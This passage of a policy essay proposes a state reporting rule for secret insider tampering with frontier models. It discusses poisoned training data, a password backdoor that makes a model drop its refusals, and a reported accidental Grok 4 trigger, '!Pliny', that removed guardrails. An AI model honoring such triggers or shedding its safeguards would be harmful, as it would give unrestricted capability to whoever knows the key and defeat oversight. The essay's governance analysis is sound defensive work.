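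Those basic controls do not depend on recognising poisoned data. In the owl experiment, the numbers look harmless, but a record showing that they came from one engineer's unapproved copy of a model would look suspicious. Banerjee adds that a company with a complete and unaltered copy of its training data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which could reveal the backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive, and testers might need to know roughly what misbehaviour to look for.

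A backdoor can also be dangerous even if its trigger is rarely used. Banerjee gives the example of a password that makes a model drop all its refusals. Ordinary users would never notice it, but the person who knew the password would have an unrestricted version of a highly capable system. As models improve, the number of people affected by a backdoor will become a poorer guide to the damage it can do.

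The objections are strong against a duty to detect every hidden behaviour or to investigate employees' private lives. They are weaker against a duty to keep reliable records, and weakest against a duty to report tampering that a company has already found.

### A reporting rule that needs no injury

The following wording is an illustration, not the text of any bill:

> A large frontier developer must notify the state within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that someone with legitimate access secretly made or ordered a change to a frontier model, its training data, its system prompt or its safeguards, and that the changed model reached customers or the developer's own staff. A change is secret if that person hid it from the people who normally review such changes, or from the board. The duty applies even if nobody has been harmed and even if an officer approved the change.

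This rule would cover the lone-engineer case. The 72 hours would start no later than when the colleague showed his manager the evidence, and the company would have to report even if its customer was a small retailer. The rule would also cover the prompt-edit case, because the employee evaded review and the altered chatbot reached the public. It would apply whether or not the posts could have contributed to a catastrophe.

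The rule also covers the executive case, because the chief executive ordered the change and hid it from the board, and his own approval is no excuse. But the company has to send the report, and he runs the company, so the rule would achieve little until someone outside his circle found out. Concealing known tampering past the deadline would break the law, so California's general whistleblower law would then protect even a data engineer who reported it. The rule would not cover the change if the chief executive owned the whole company and his directors and reviewers all knew, because the change would then be secret only from the public.

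The secrecy requirement is meant to limit false alarms. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week to its data and prompts, and staff skip the review for 1% of them, usually because they are in a hurry. A rule that covered every skipped review would produce about 520 reports a year from that company alone. Requiring secrecy would remove most of these, but the company would have three days to judge whether an engineer had hidden a change or had just been careless. Many companies would report doubtful cases to be safe. Some of the employees under suspicion will be innocent, so the reports should leave out their names.

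Authorised tests could also trigger the rule. A security company in one of Banerjee and Aarne's red-team exercises might secretly alter a live prompt to see whether anyone noticed. The rule would need to exempt such tests, but only those whose plan had been recorded in advance by someone independent of the tester. Otherwise, an insider who was caught could claim to have been testing the company's defences.

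Some backdoors are accidental. According to Banerjee, xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X full of Pliny the Liberator's instructions for bypassing safeguards, and users could then remove the model's guardrails by typing "!Pliny". Banerjee found no evidence that anyone had intended this. A company that discovered such a trigger might need weeks to rule out an insider. If it filed a report that turned out to be wrong about the cause, the state would still have learned of a real defect in a widely used model.

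Legislators could deal with minor lapses separately by asking each company for a quarterly count of changes that had skipped review. The count could go in the regular risk summaries that large developers must already send the states. If one company's count tripled, officials could ask why without reading hundreds of reports.
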